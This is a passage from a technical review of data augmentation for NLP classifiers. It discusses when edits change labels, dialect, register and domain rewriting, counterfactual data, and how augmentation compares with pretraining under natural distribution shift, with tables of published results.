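| Sentiment | Just an average comedic dateflick but not a waste of time | Just an average comic story but don't waste time | favorable → unfavorable |
| Cyberbullying | You were naive | You are stupid | harmless → bullying |
| Type of question | What fowl grabs the spotlight after the Chinese Year of the Monkey? | Who is the spotlight after Chinese New Year? | animal → person |
| Entailment | Lake Titicaca has a naval installation | Lake Havasu has a naval installation | follows → does not follow |

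Grammaticality labels are even easier to invalidate. Deleting "have" from "The children have eaten lunch" makes the sentence ungrammatical, as do many other random deletions and swaps. By contrast, a report on a football match is still about football after losing several words, because the remaining words still indicate the topic.

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, turned this intuition into a measure. The sensitivity of a text is roughly the number of separate parts that someone could change, one at a time, to alter the label. If P_1, P_2 and so on are parts that do not overlap, then

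sensitivity(x) = max Σ_i Var( f(x with P_i replaced) )

Here f gives the label as a number from −1 to 1. The variance is over replacements that are plausible under a language model, and the maximum is over all ways of dividing the text. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all ten sampled replacements for "gorgeous" left the review favorable, so that word contributes 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included both "bleak" and "beautiful", and that word contributes 0.58.

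Across 15 tasks, Hahn and colleagues found higher sensitivity on the harder GLUE tasks, such as entailment and grammaticality, than on simple classification of reviews and sentences. A reasonable ranking from safest to riskiest to augment is therefore topic, sentiment, entailment and grammaticality, although their results support only the broad division between simple and harder tasks.

### Missing words in speech

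Loud noise or a wide mask can remove a word from the audio while the transcript still contains it. *Looking Enhances Listening* (2020) distinguishes ordinary noise, which overlaps with speech, from white noise that completely replaces a word. No listener could recover the replaced word from its own sound.

*Effective Decoder Masking for Transformer Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* calls SpecAugment label-preserving, which is reasonable for short masks in a long sentence but not for a mask that covers a whole spoken command. Some developers remove words deliberately, as in *Semantic Mask for Transformer based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019). *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking* (2020) silences up to 60% of words on average, but also gives the recognizer an accompanying image. Without the image, the recognizer could often do little more than guess the missing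 words.

### How often the label changes

The hate speech study checked the first 500 sentences from each augmentation method by hand. The table gives the percentage whose label no longer fitted.

| Method | Bullying posts | Harmless posts | Favorable reviews | Unfavorable reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary synonyms | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Words with similar embeddings | 3.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
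| Masked language model | 5.0% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Back-translation | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the errors are harmless posts labeled as bullying, because replacing the only abusive word in a post makes it harmless, but a random replacement seldom makes a harmless post abusive. The rates are rough because the first 500 sentences are not a random sample. They would probably be higher for more sensitive tasks.

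Translation can soften text in the same way. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a language model to judge whether prompts were harmful, before and after translating them from English. The two judgments agreed for 92.6% of the prompts, and 6.7% of the harmful ones were judged benign after translation. Some of these changes may be the judge's mistakes, which the study could not separate from translation errors.

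### From wrong copies to a wrong answer

Suppose a developer makes k altered copies of each correctly labeled original, and a fraction q of the copies have the wrong label. Each original then accounts for k + 1 training examples, of which kq are wrong on average, so

share of wrong labels = kq / (k + 1)

With four copies and q = 10%, the share is 0.4/5, or 8%. With 16 copies, the number that Wei and Zou recommend for very small training sets, it is 9.4%. Repeating the originals lowers the share, to 5% if each original appears four times alongside its four copies.

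Whether 8% is harmful depends on where the errors fall. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, first considered errors spread evenly over all texts and all wrong labels. If there are c labels, a fraction ε of examples are wrong and a text truly has a certain label with probability p, then the probability in the noisy data is

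p′ = p · (1 − cε/(c − 1)) + ε/(c − 1)

When ε is below (c − 1)/c, the expression in parentheses is positive, so the label with the highest p also has the highest p′. An ideal classifier with unlimited data would therefore still choose correctly at any error rate below 50% for two labels, or 90% for ten. If mislabeled examples of a given class always receive the same wrong label, the limit is 50% however many labels there are.

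Augmentation errors are rarely spread so evenly, because the same edit causes the same error repeatedly. Suppose all the errors in the 8% example come from deleting "not" in sentences such as "the food was not good". If sentences like "the food was good" make up 12% of the training data, two thirds of them are now labeled unfavorable, and the classifier learns the wrong label for all of them. Oyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data and found that errors concentrated on the most clear-cut examples significantly reduced accuracy, even at overall error rates of 10% and 20%.

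Zhou and colleagues directly measured the harm from wrong labels in text. They trained two large pretrained transformers on 32 examples of an entailment task, added copies made with Wei and Zou's random word edits (EDA), and identified the wrong labels by hand.

| Training data | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 61.4% | 82.0% |
| With EDA copies | 58.3% | 77.4% |
| Wrongly labeled copies replaced by originals | 59.4% | 80.8% |
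| Wrong labels corrected | 61.1% | 83.4% |

For DeBERTa, replacing the wrongly labeled copies recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy. Correcting their labels raised accuracy above the level reached with the originals alone. The corrections were partly subjective, and the researchers marked any sentence too garbled to understand as "not entailed".

### Labels tied to positions

In some tasks, even a faithful rewording can make the labels wrong. Coreference resolution, for example, means finding the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. In "Yesterday Maria met her brother", the labels link the second word, "Maria", with the fourth, "her". If back-translation produces "Maria met her brother yesterday" and the program copies the labels by position, they now link "met" with "brother".

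Biswas and Dyer (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, tested this procedure in Bengali, which has over 250 million speakers but only one hand-labeled coreference collection. They trained on 41 documents, with or without an altered copy of each, and tested on 71 others. For comparison, they made other copies by using a masked language model to replace 20% of the words, which leaves every word position unchanged. The table gives F1 averaged over three coreference measures.

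| Training data | Average of five models | Best model (MuRIL-Large) |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| With back-translation | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| With word replacement | 63.9 | 64.7 |

Back-translation caused a small but statistically significant average loss, while the loss from word replacement was not significant. Without training on coreference, the models averaged 63.1, so back-translation canceled about two thirds of the benefit of training. But MuRIL-Large alone accounted for 70% of the total loss, and mBERT did not get worse.

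Biswas and Dyer attribute the result to misplaced labels, but they did not test back-translation with correctly placed labels, so the new wording may account for part of the loss. Misplaced labels also occurred in the Hausa and Fongbe experiments of Adjovi and colleagues. Matching each original word with its translation before transferring the labels would address the misplacement, though the matching program also makes mistakes.

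### Human checks and filters

People can check whether each new text fits its label. Cegin and colleagues checked a sample themselves, using an application they built. It showed the original, its label and one new version, and they judged whether the new version kept both the meaning and the label. The application grouped all the versions of one sentence together to make checking easier. Checking every text is expensive. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid 15 cents per check and had three people check each entailment example. At that price, checking 10,000 augmented examples with three checks each would cost $4,500.

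Automatic filters take less work. The hate speech study kept a new sentence only if its similarity to the original, calculated from BERT's internal representations, was at least 0.90. This reduced label errors to 0.6% or less, but it discarded over half of the back-translations and over three quarters of the masked language model's sentences. High similarity also doesn't guarantee a correct label. For example, the filter accepted "you call naive" as a version of "You were naive". A strict threshold favors sentences close to the original, but preparing for natural shift may require very different wording.

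A classifier can instead predict the label of each new text, and texts whose predicted label differs from the original are discarded. This removes many errors, but it also removes correctly labeled texts that the classifier gets wrong, which are often the hard cases most useful for training it. A large language model is not always more accurate. When *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) had one label unaltered examples, it agreed with 95% of the labels for film reviews but only 67.5% for question types, so as a filter it would have rejected nearly a third of the original questions.

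### Writing text for a chosen label

Developers can also give the label to the model that writes the new text. *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation* (2018) does this for word replacement. *Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) extends the idea to other language models by putting the label in front of each text during training, so that the model learns to write text that matches the label. *STA* (2023) describes a trade-off in which more varied text is less likely to match its label.

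Inoshita gave Llama 3.1 8B only the name of an emotion and asked for a new comment expressing it. On the 13-emotion dataset, this raised F1 from 46.0 to 52.2, a smaller gain than from paraphrasing or repeating real examples. With 28 emotions, the rarest of which had only three training examples, the classifier never correctly recognized six of the emotions. Inoshita concludes that it matters more for new examples to resemble the real examples of their class than to be varied. The tests were in-distribution, where close resemblance is an advantage, so the conclusion may not hold under natural shift.

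Zhou and colleagues instead change the label on purpose. Their method, FlipDA, has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original examples.
2. Combine each text with a label, hide some of the words and have the language model T5 fill the gaps. Some of the results keep the original label, and others need a different one.
3. Use the classifier to estimate the probability of each label for each new text. For every original, keep the most probable new text for each label.
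4. Train the classifier again on the original and selected texts.

In one example, T5 changed a report that hackers had entered a university server into a report that they had not, so a statement about the break-in no longer followed from it. Such pairs show the classifier which words determine the answer.

With 32 training examples per task, DeBERTa averaged 77.4 over eight language-understanding tasks without augmentation and 80.2 with FlipDA. The seven other augmentation methods tested all lowered the average. On six of the tasks, the average was 74.7 without augmentation, 74.3 after adding only texts with unchanged labels, 76.7 after adding only texts with changed labels, and 78.6 after adding both.

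FlipDA still relies on a classifier trained on very few examples to identify which new labels are correct. Its selection rule helps preserve variety by selecting new texts from every original. When Zhou and colleagues instead kept the texts with the highest probabilities overall, the average fell from 78.6 to 77.0. Filtering and relabeling also improved most of the older methods, but lowered one version of back-translation from 76.4 to 75.9, probably because its texts already had little variety. All these tests were in-distribution.

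### Reviews that people rewrote

Kaushik and colleagues had people do the rewriting and tested the result under natural shift. They paid workers 65 cents per film review to reverse its sentiment without making unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes. A worker might change "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes", and 3 stars to 8. The researchers rejected about 2% of the rewritten reviews. Such texts are called counterfactually augmented data because they show what the review might have said if the opinion had been different.

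The rewriting is meant to break accidental associations between words and labels. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted an unfavorable opinion and "romantic" a favorable one. Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data they appeared equally with both labels and no longer helped predict the label. The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their rewritten versions.

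| Test reviews | BERT, originals | BERT, with rewrites | Recurrent, originals | Recurrent, with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, original | 90.2% | 88.5% | 80.4% | 81.5% |
| Films, rewritten | 86.1% | 95.1% | 59.6% | 92.0% |
| Amazon products | 80.0% | 85.1% | 65.9% | 82.7% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% | 55.3% | 68.7% |
| Yelp | 85.3% | 89.4% | 78.0% | 86.2% |

BERT improved by 3.6 to 5.1 points on the three unfamiliar sources but lost 1.7 points on film reviews, so the gain cannot be due to greater general accuracy. This is better evidence of robustness than most label-preserving edits have produced. The comparison holds the number of reviews constant but not the cost of obtaining them, since the originals already existed.

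The success did not carry over to entailment. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used Kaushik and colleagues' entailment data, which consist of 1,700 sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset and 6,600 rewritten versions. RoBERTa trained on these 8,300 pairs did no better on MNLI, which covers a wider range of genres, than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. Adding the rewrites to the 1,700 originals did improve performance, but they helped no more than ordinary new examples. Small edits repeat most of the original wording, and the augmented set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary one.

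Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a passage describes two children eating pizza, and workers always reverse the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number "two" then appears with both labels, just as an irrelevant word would, so the classifier learns to ignore it and will miss the contradiction if a statement mentions three children. In Joshi and He's simplified linear model, training on such edits does worse than training without augmentation when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful signal.

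Real edits showed the same problem. RoBERTa trained only on edits that insert words scored 55% on edits that involve negation, compared with 69% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. Including more kinds of edit improved accuracy on MNLI without adding examples. Workers had also often used "not" to create contradictions, which strengthened SNLI's misleading association between negative words and contradiction. On examples where a negative word did not indicate a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% with counterfactual training and 63.3% with ordinary data.

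Pretraining also matters. On MNLI, counterfactual data changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's, which had more pretraining, from 73.8% to 70.0%. Kaushik and colleagues' gains on reviews came from BERT and weaker models, so a better-pretrained classifier might gain less. Larger edits could add some of the missing variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) reports that looser, machine-generated rewrites sometimes outperformed human ones on sentiment.

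## Rewriting text to cover other dialects, registers and domains

Most word edits and paraphrases add variety that isn't tailored to a particular use. A developer who knows how the text in real use will differ from the training text can instead rewrite the training text to resemble what the model will encounter. The table shows three ways to rewrite a sentence from an unfavorable product review without changing its label.

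| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | The battery doesn't last, and there is no charger in the box |
| Dialect | The battery don't last, and it's no charger in the box |
| Register | ugh battery dies so fast n theres no charger in the box |
| Domain | The hot water doesn't last, and there is no kettle in the room |

The dialect version uses two grammatical features of African American English. The register version could be a text message, and the domain version is about a hotel.

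### Dialect rules from linguists' records

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote rules for 189 grammatical features found across 50 English dialects. They took the features from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record how common each feature is in each variety. One rule, for Singapore English, turns "The thief was caught by the police" into "The thief give the police catch". It works as follows:

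1. Use a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, to find a passive verb and the person or thing doing the action.
2. Keep the subject, "the thief", and put "give" after it.
3. Add whoever does the action, "the police".
4. Add the main verb in its basic form, "catch".

To produce a dialect, the program goes through that dialect's rules in turn. It always applies the rules for obligatory features, applies those for moderately common features 60% of the time, and applies those for rare features 30% of the time.

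Ziems and colleagues had 72 speakers of ten dialects compare about 19,000 original and rewritten sentences and mark any change that looked ungrammatical. Of the 92 rewriting rules with enough examples to judge, 74 were correct more than 95% of the time, and all were correct at least 81% of the time. But errors add up when a sentence has many changes. Only 66.1% of the questions rewritten in Indian English were acceptable, which is about the rate expected if each question had eight changes and each change had a 95% chance of being correct. Some dialects had very few judges, and only one of the 72 spoke urban African American English.

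The researchers then trained models to answer questions about a passage, rewriting only the questions. For two dialects, speakers corrected or removed the faulty changes in the test questions. The table gives F1 for RoBERTa.

| Test questions | Trained on standard English | Trained on the same dialect | Trained on a mixture of dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 81.8 | – | 80.6 |
| Singapore, made by rules | 68.8 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
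| Urban African American, made by rules | 76.6 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| Indian, made by rules | 76.1 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Indian, corrected by speakers | 77.7 | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Chicano, corrected by speakers | 81.6 | 81.6 | 80.5 |

On the corrected Indian English questions, the model trained on standard English lost 4.1 points, and training on rewritten questions recovered 2.8 of them. Chicano English differs so little from standard American English in these features that there was almost no loss to recover. Training on the mixture improved scores on the more distant dialects but lowered the score on standard English by 1.2 points.

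Even the corrected questions are edited output from the rules, so they mostly contain features that the rules already cover, which do not include vocabulary. *DADA* (2023) trains a small add-on to the model for each dialect rule, and *TADA* (2023) trains one that works across tasks. Both report results on text that rules had converted into African American English, so they have the same weakness.

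### Tests on real dialect text

Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, measured how much this can matter. He trained a language model on real sentences from five Korean dialects, or on standard sentences into which rules had inserted regional words. The test used 1,000 real dialect sentences. For each task he calculated

recovery = (score with synthetic data − original score) / (score with real data − original score)

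With 8,600 training examples of either kind, synthetic data achieved 64% of the gain from real data in translating dialect into standard Korean, 71% in identifying the region and 68% in writing dialect. With 26,600 synthetic examples and about three times as much training, that share rose to 91% for identifying the region but hardly changed for the other two tasks. The rules still depended on real data, however, because Han had extracted the regional words from the same collection.

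Recovery was 119% on a different score for the writing task, which counted words typical of the right region, as if synthetic dialect were better than real dialect. But the rules could insert every word on the scoring list. Han then withheld a fifth of these words from the rules and scored the model only on them. Recovery on a related score, the overall density of dialect words, fell from 91.8% to 8.1%, while the scores that did not depend on the list stayed about the same. The model had learned very few dialect words beyond those it saw in training.

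Imitating a dialect may not be the best way to prepare a model for it. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on standard German, Italian and Arabic web text. They changed spellings in some versions of the text to imitate the systematic sound differences between dialects, and added random letter errors in others. They then trained simple classifiers on standard text and tested them on dialect text. The table averages the scores on three tasks per language.

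| Additional pretraining | German dialects | Italian dialects | Arabic dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 46.7 | 59.6 |
| Unaltered standard text | 41.4 | 49.6 | 63.3 |
| Dialect-like sound changes | 43.1 | 48.9 | 61.8 |
| Random letter errors | 45.2 | 50.3 | 63.2 |

Srivastava and Chiang found that random errors did better than dialect-like changes on eight of the nine tasks, although they had matched the two for how much each broke up words. The average gain across all the methods was 3.0 points, but unaltered text alone gained 2.8. Letter errors helped most in German, where the dialects tested differ from the standard mainly in spelling, and added nothing in Arabic, where vocabulary and grammar differ more.

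Developers now also ask language models to rewrite text in a dialect. *Trans-EnV* (2025) used these models to create test questions in 38 varieties of English, including those of second-language learners, by applying features that linguists have described. Human judges found over 90% of the changes valid for most of the models. But there were only three judges, chosen for their academic-level English, and they could not have been native speakers of all 38 varieties.

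*Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) describes creating training data with a language model that rewrites standard sentences with dialect features and a synthesizer that converts them to speech. Compared with synthetic standard speech, this data raised BLEU for translation into English from 25.4 to 26.2 for Japanese and from 31.6 to 32.5 for German. The improvement is small, but the method needs no dialect recordings for training.

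### Whether simulated dialect is a caricature

Simulated dialect can sound like mockery. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gives its annotators the example of text that piles up dialect features in a way no real speaker would. According to *DialectLLM* (2026), rule-based methods often exaggerate dialect like this.

Language models may not avoid the problem, because they learn partly from imitations of dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined C4, a large collection of web text used for pretraining. Annotators judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies' social media accounts. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' imitations contained stereotypes and were more positive in tone than text by real speakers.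 If a model makes an unfavorable review more positive while changing its dialect, the label may no longer fit, and a classifier could learn to associate the dialect with praise.

Ziems and colleagues reply that their rules come from documented speech, that speakers checked them and that developers can adjust how often each feature appears. They acknowledge that the default rate may be higher than some speakers would use. RoBERTa did score 1.6 points lower on the Indian English questions before speakers corrected them. Users must also agree not to use the program for mockery, which addresses misuse but does not make the training text more accurate. *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties* (2024) imposes a similar ban and does not claim that its rules reproduce any one dialect.

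Exaggeration probably matters less for a classifier, which only has to understand dialect, than for a model that writes it to users. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) examines whether Black Americans want models to write African American English at all. Where enough real dialect text exists, training on it avoids the risk of simulation. *DiaLLM* (2026), for example, continued the pretraining of three families of language models on 18 varieties from the International Corpus of English.

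### From formal to informal text

Formality involves several things, including seriousness and how well the writer and reader know each other, but *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) notes that researchers usually treat text as either formal or informal. Their standard dataset consists of sentences from Yahoo Answers, each in a formal and an informal version. A model trained on these pairs can rewrite formal training text as informal text, a task called style transfer. Developers can also use style transfer to make informal messages formal before classifying them, as *Semi-Supervised Formality Style Transfer with Consistency Training* (2022) mentions.

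Chen, Neves and Solorio (2022), in *Style Transfer as Data Augmentation*, used style transfer to create training data for models that find names of people, places and organizations in tweets. They started with labeled news and other formal text, and marked the start and end of each name so that its label would carry over to the rewritten text. The rewriting model learned from the Yahoo pairs and from labeled tweets. It was also trained to turn each rewritten sentence back into the original, which discouraged changes of meaning. For every sentence, the program generated ten candidates and kept the one with the best combined score for informal style, preserved meaning, fluency and difference from the original.

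The table gives F1 on real tweets after training BERT on different sentences.

| Training sentences | F1 |
|---|---|
| 4,000 from news articles | 36.8 |
| 4,000 rewritten, using 10 to 20 tweet examples per type of name | 49.4 |
| 4,000 rewritten, using 1,024 tweets | 52.9 |
| 4,000 rewritten, using all the training tweets | 57.3 |
| 1,000 real tweets | 68.4 |
| 4,000 real tweets | 76.6 |

Style transfer raised F1 by 13 to 21 points, but training directly on 1,024 labeled tweets works much better. Rewriting is more useful when there are only a few labeled tweets, or when the rewritten sentences are added to real tweets. With enough rewritten sentences, training on both did better than training on real tweets alone for four of the five kinds of formal text.

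Some of this gain comes from changes other than register, because the rewriting model also replaced some names with others and made sentences shorter, like those in tweets. The method also had to keep the labels in place. Without a rule requiring the output to have correctly matched markers around names, F1 with 1,000 rewritten news sentences fell from 54.1 to 15.8.

### From one domain to another

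SSMBA, a method from Ng and colleagues, hides some of the words in a sentence and uses a masked language model to fill the gaps. Its general form does not target a particular domain. The idea is that natural sentences make up a tiny part of all possible word sequences. Hiding or replacing words moves a sentence out of that part, and the language model brings it back at a slightly different place. On reviews of baby clothes, altering 45% of the words worked best, and even altering 95% was better than no augmentation. On the more sensitive entailment task, heavy alteration made results worse than no augmentation.

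SSMBA improved results on unfamiliar reviews and entailment examples, and it also helped translation from German into Romansh, a Swiss language with about 40,000 native speakers. It raised the BLEU score of a German-to-Romansh model trained on press releases and similar text from 12.2 to 14.7 on blog posts, but only from 51.5 to 52.0 on in-distribution text. For a German-to-English model trained on medical text, it raised BLEU from 10.2 to 10.7 on four other domains but lowered it from 57.0 to 54.9 on medical text.

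Filling random gaps might turn a knife into a fork, but it will seldom turn a kitchen review into an airline review. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2022), in *DoCoGen*, designed a method to do that. It finds the words that tie a text to its domain, replaces them with words from another domain and keeps the original label. For a word w and a domain D, it calculates

ρ(w, D) = P(D | w) · (1 − H / ln N)

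P(D | w) is the probability that a text containing w comes from D. H is the entropy, which measures how evenly w is spread over the N domains. The program hides w if ρ is higher for the original domain than for the new one by more than a threshold, such as 0.08. Suppose there are four domains, and a text containing "blade" has a 90% chance of being a kitchen review, while the other three domains are equally likely. The value of ρ is then 0.59 higher for kitchen than for electronics, so the program hides "blade" when it turns a kitchen review into an electronics review. If "excellent" is equally common in all four domains, its ρ is 0 and the word stays.

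The language model T5 then fills the gaps, guided by a list of numbers that represents the new domain. It learns this by restoring hidden words in unlabeled texts. In one example, a complaint about a bent knife blade became a complaint about a flimsy iPod. A filter discards any result that a classifier does not assign to the intended domain. In a small human evaluation, the intended label fitted 80% of the new reviews and 88% of the originals.

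Calderon and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 labeled reviews from one domain and 16 rewritten versions of each, then tested them on real reviews from other domains. The table gives average accuracy. In the first column, the rewriting model had seen unlabeled reviews from the test domain.

| Added reviews | Test domain known | Test domain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Random word edits (EDA) | 79.5% | 81.4% |
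| Random words hidden and refilled | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| Random words hidden, refilled for another domain | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| DoCoGen with filter | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Similar real reviews from the test domain | 86.6% | 85.8% |

Much of the gain came from choosing which words to hide, especially when the test domain was known. DoCoGen then achieved 38% of the improvement that similar real reviews gave. It also helped identify what people wanted in technical help conversations, where F1 rose from 71.6 to 75.4 without the filter. The benefit for reviews disappeared once the ordinary classifier had enough labeled examples to exceed about 85%.

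### From one author to another

Hospital notes vary in style by author, which can mislead a classifier. If one doctor treats most of the pneumonia patients, the classifier may learn to recognize that doctor's style instead of the disease, and it will then not work at another hospital. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) therefore estimated what each note would have looked like if someone else had written it.

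Asking a language model to imitate another doctor can introduce false facts. A doctor whose patients have high blood pressure may always record it, and a model could mistake this habit for style and invent a reading. Feder and colleagues instead matched patients with similar medicines, laboratory results and earlier caregivers. In their main hospital experiments, they did not rewrite the words at all. They turned each note into a list of numbers x and estimated the note that caregiver c would have written at discharge as

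x_new = x_earlier + (x′_discharge − x′_earlier)

Here x_earlier is the patient's own earlier note, and the two x′ terms are notes about a matched patient whose discharge summary c wrote.

The classifiers were trained on notes from a Boston hospital and tested on notes from other collections. The method raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 on the task of identifying medical conditions. The table gives F1 on a different task, finding private details that remain after names and addresses are removed.

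| Training | Original hospital | Other collection |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| With extra notes from a language model | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| With more weight on rare pairings of caregiver and label | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| With estimated notes by other caregivers | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Notes that a language model wrote without matching gave the best result at the original hospital and the worst elsewhere. The estimated notes added 5.0 points on the other collection but only 0.4 at the original hospital, so most of their gain is effective robustness.

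Feder and colleagues selected restaurant reviews for training so that mentioning food was correlated with the rating, then had GPT-4 rewrite reviews as if by someone more or less inclined to mention food. When the correlation changed in the test reviews, accuracy was 64% without augmentation, 62% with unmatched rewriting and 75% with matched rewriting. The reviews were real, but the researchers created the shift themselves.

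Rewriting a hospital note carries a greater risk. In a published example with an invented patient, GPT-4 shortened a discharge summary and kept the diagnosis of pneumonia but dropped the patient's history of high blood pressure. The new note would still be correctly labeled for training a pneumonia classifier, but not for training one that detects high blood pressure.

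## Augmentation compared with pretraining in language models

Most of the text classifiers described so far started from a pretrained transformer. Pretraining text covers many subjects and styles, so pretraining may already protect a classifier from natural shift, which would leave less for augmentation to improve.

### Older networks and pretrained transformers

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) divided datasets by source or paired similar ones, then trained models on one source and tested them on another. The table gives the in-distribution and then the out-of-distribution score for five of these shifts. In the caption and news tasks, the model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the score is 100 times the correlation with human ratings. The other scores are accuracies.

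| Training → test | Recurrent | Convolutional | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review excerpts → full reviews | 87.5, 78.0 | 85.3, 81.0 | 91.9, 87.5 | 93.6, 88.3 | 95.6, 92.8 |
| Full film reviews → excerpts | 89.9, 63.7 | 91.0, 83.0 | 91.8, 87.6 | 92.9, 88.6 | 94.3, 91.0 |
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7, 38.3 | 81.8, 62.0 | 91.8, 89.5 | 92.8, 90.5 | 94.2, 94.3 |
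| Headlines → other news sentences | 66.2, −1.9 | 67.4, 9.8 | 87.0, 69.9 | 88.3, 63.6 | 91.3, 75.5 |
| American → Chinese restaurants | 88.0, 87.2 | 89.6, 88.6 | 90.8, 91.0 | 91.0, 90.6 | 93.0, 90.8 |

The pretrained transformers usually lost much less performance than the older networks, but the difference depended on the shift. On video captions, the recurrent network lost 37 points, while RoBERTa lost none. On restaurant reviews, every model lost little, and RoBERTa lost slightly more than the older networks. BERT Base's performance also fell with larger changes of subject, such as from baby clothes to music.

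Higher general accuracy does not fully explain the advantage. After training on full film reviews, BERT Base and the convolutional network scored within a point of each other in-distribution, but BERT Base scored almost 5 points higher on excerpts.

Model size made little difference to how much performance fell under shift. BERT Large lost about as much as BERT Base, or more, on all five shifts. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, sometimes increased the loss. DistilBERT lost 10.2 points when it moved from questions about CNN articles to ones about Daily Mail articles, while BERT Base lost 6.6. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT Large but was trained on about ten times as much text, generally lost less. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that larger and more diverse pretraining data helped, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the amount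 of text from that of its diversity.

Pretraining also helped classifiers detect unfamiliar text, which lets a developer send doubtful cases to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film review classifiers unrelated text and set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of it. At that threshold, a recurrent network wrongly flagged 92% of ordinary reviews on average, and BERT Large flagged 31%.

Pretrained models still score lower on data from new sources. In *GLUE-X*, a broader benchmark, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 19 pretrained models on eight language-understanding tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. Average scores fell by about a fifth. The best model's score, from ELECTRA Large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while the score for people given only instructions and a few examples fell from 87.1 to 80.1.

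The losses varied greatly by task. ELECTRA Large fell from 97.3 to 94.7 on sentiment but from 74.3 to 37.9 on grammaticality, where people scored 59.0 on the new data. Size again mattered less than the type of model. ALBERT Base, with 12 million parameters, lost 20.9% of its score, and BERT Large, with 335 million, lost 21.0%.

### Augmentation compared with more data and filtering

In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared four ways of improving pretrained models. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI, an entailment dataset, and BERT on Natural Questions, which asks models to find answers in a passage. The four methods were:

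- adding other datasets for the same task
- adding copies altered by random word edits (EDA)
- debiasing, which changes the training procedure so that the model relies less on misleading patterns
- filtering out the 90% of examples that are easiest to answer from such patterns

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with out-of-distribution scores averaged over several tests.

| Training | Entailment, in-distribution | Entailment, out-of-distribution | Questions, in-distribution | Questions, out-of-distribution |
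|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 89.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| With other datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 42.7 |
| With augmentation | 87.2 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 32.4 |
| With debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
| After filtering | 62.6 | 65.8 | 49.6 | 21.4 |

Augmentation raised the average entailment score almost as much as real data from another source did, but almost all of the gain came from HANS, a synthetic test that supplies three of the ten scores in the average. HANS contains sentence pairs such as "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" and "The manager saw the tourists", where the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. The other seven scores averaged 68.4 without augmentation and 68.5 with it. Filtering, which had the highest overall average, also averaged 68.4 on those seven.

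The question-answering tests are closer to natural shift, since they include film plots, textbooks and biomedical text. On these tests, training on five additional datasets raised accuracy by almost 10 points, while augmentation lowered it slightly. The comparison gives real data an advantage, because the extra datasets contained many new questions and passages, and their creators had already paid for the labels.

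Gokhale and colleagues also tested the models against deliberate attacks. With augmentation, an automatic attacker needed an average of 55.1 attempts to fool the entailment model, up from 53.6. Augmentation raised accuracy from 77.0% to 80.2% on a test that replaced words with synonyms, as EDA does, but lowered it from 81.3% to 77.7% on one that swapped letters. Filtering raised the average on the entailment tests but reduced average accuracy over six kinds of alteration from 79.7% to 64.3%, so it did not make the model robust in general.

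### Harder shifts and large language models

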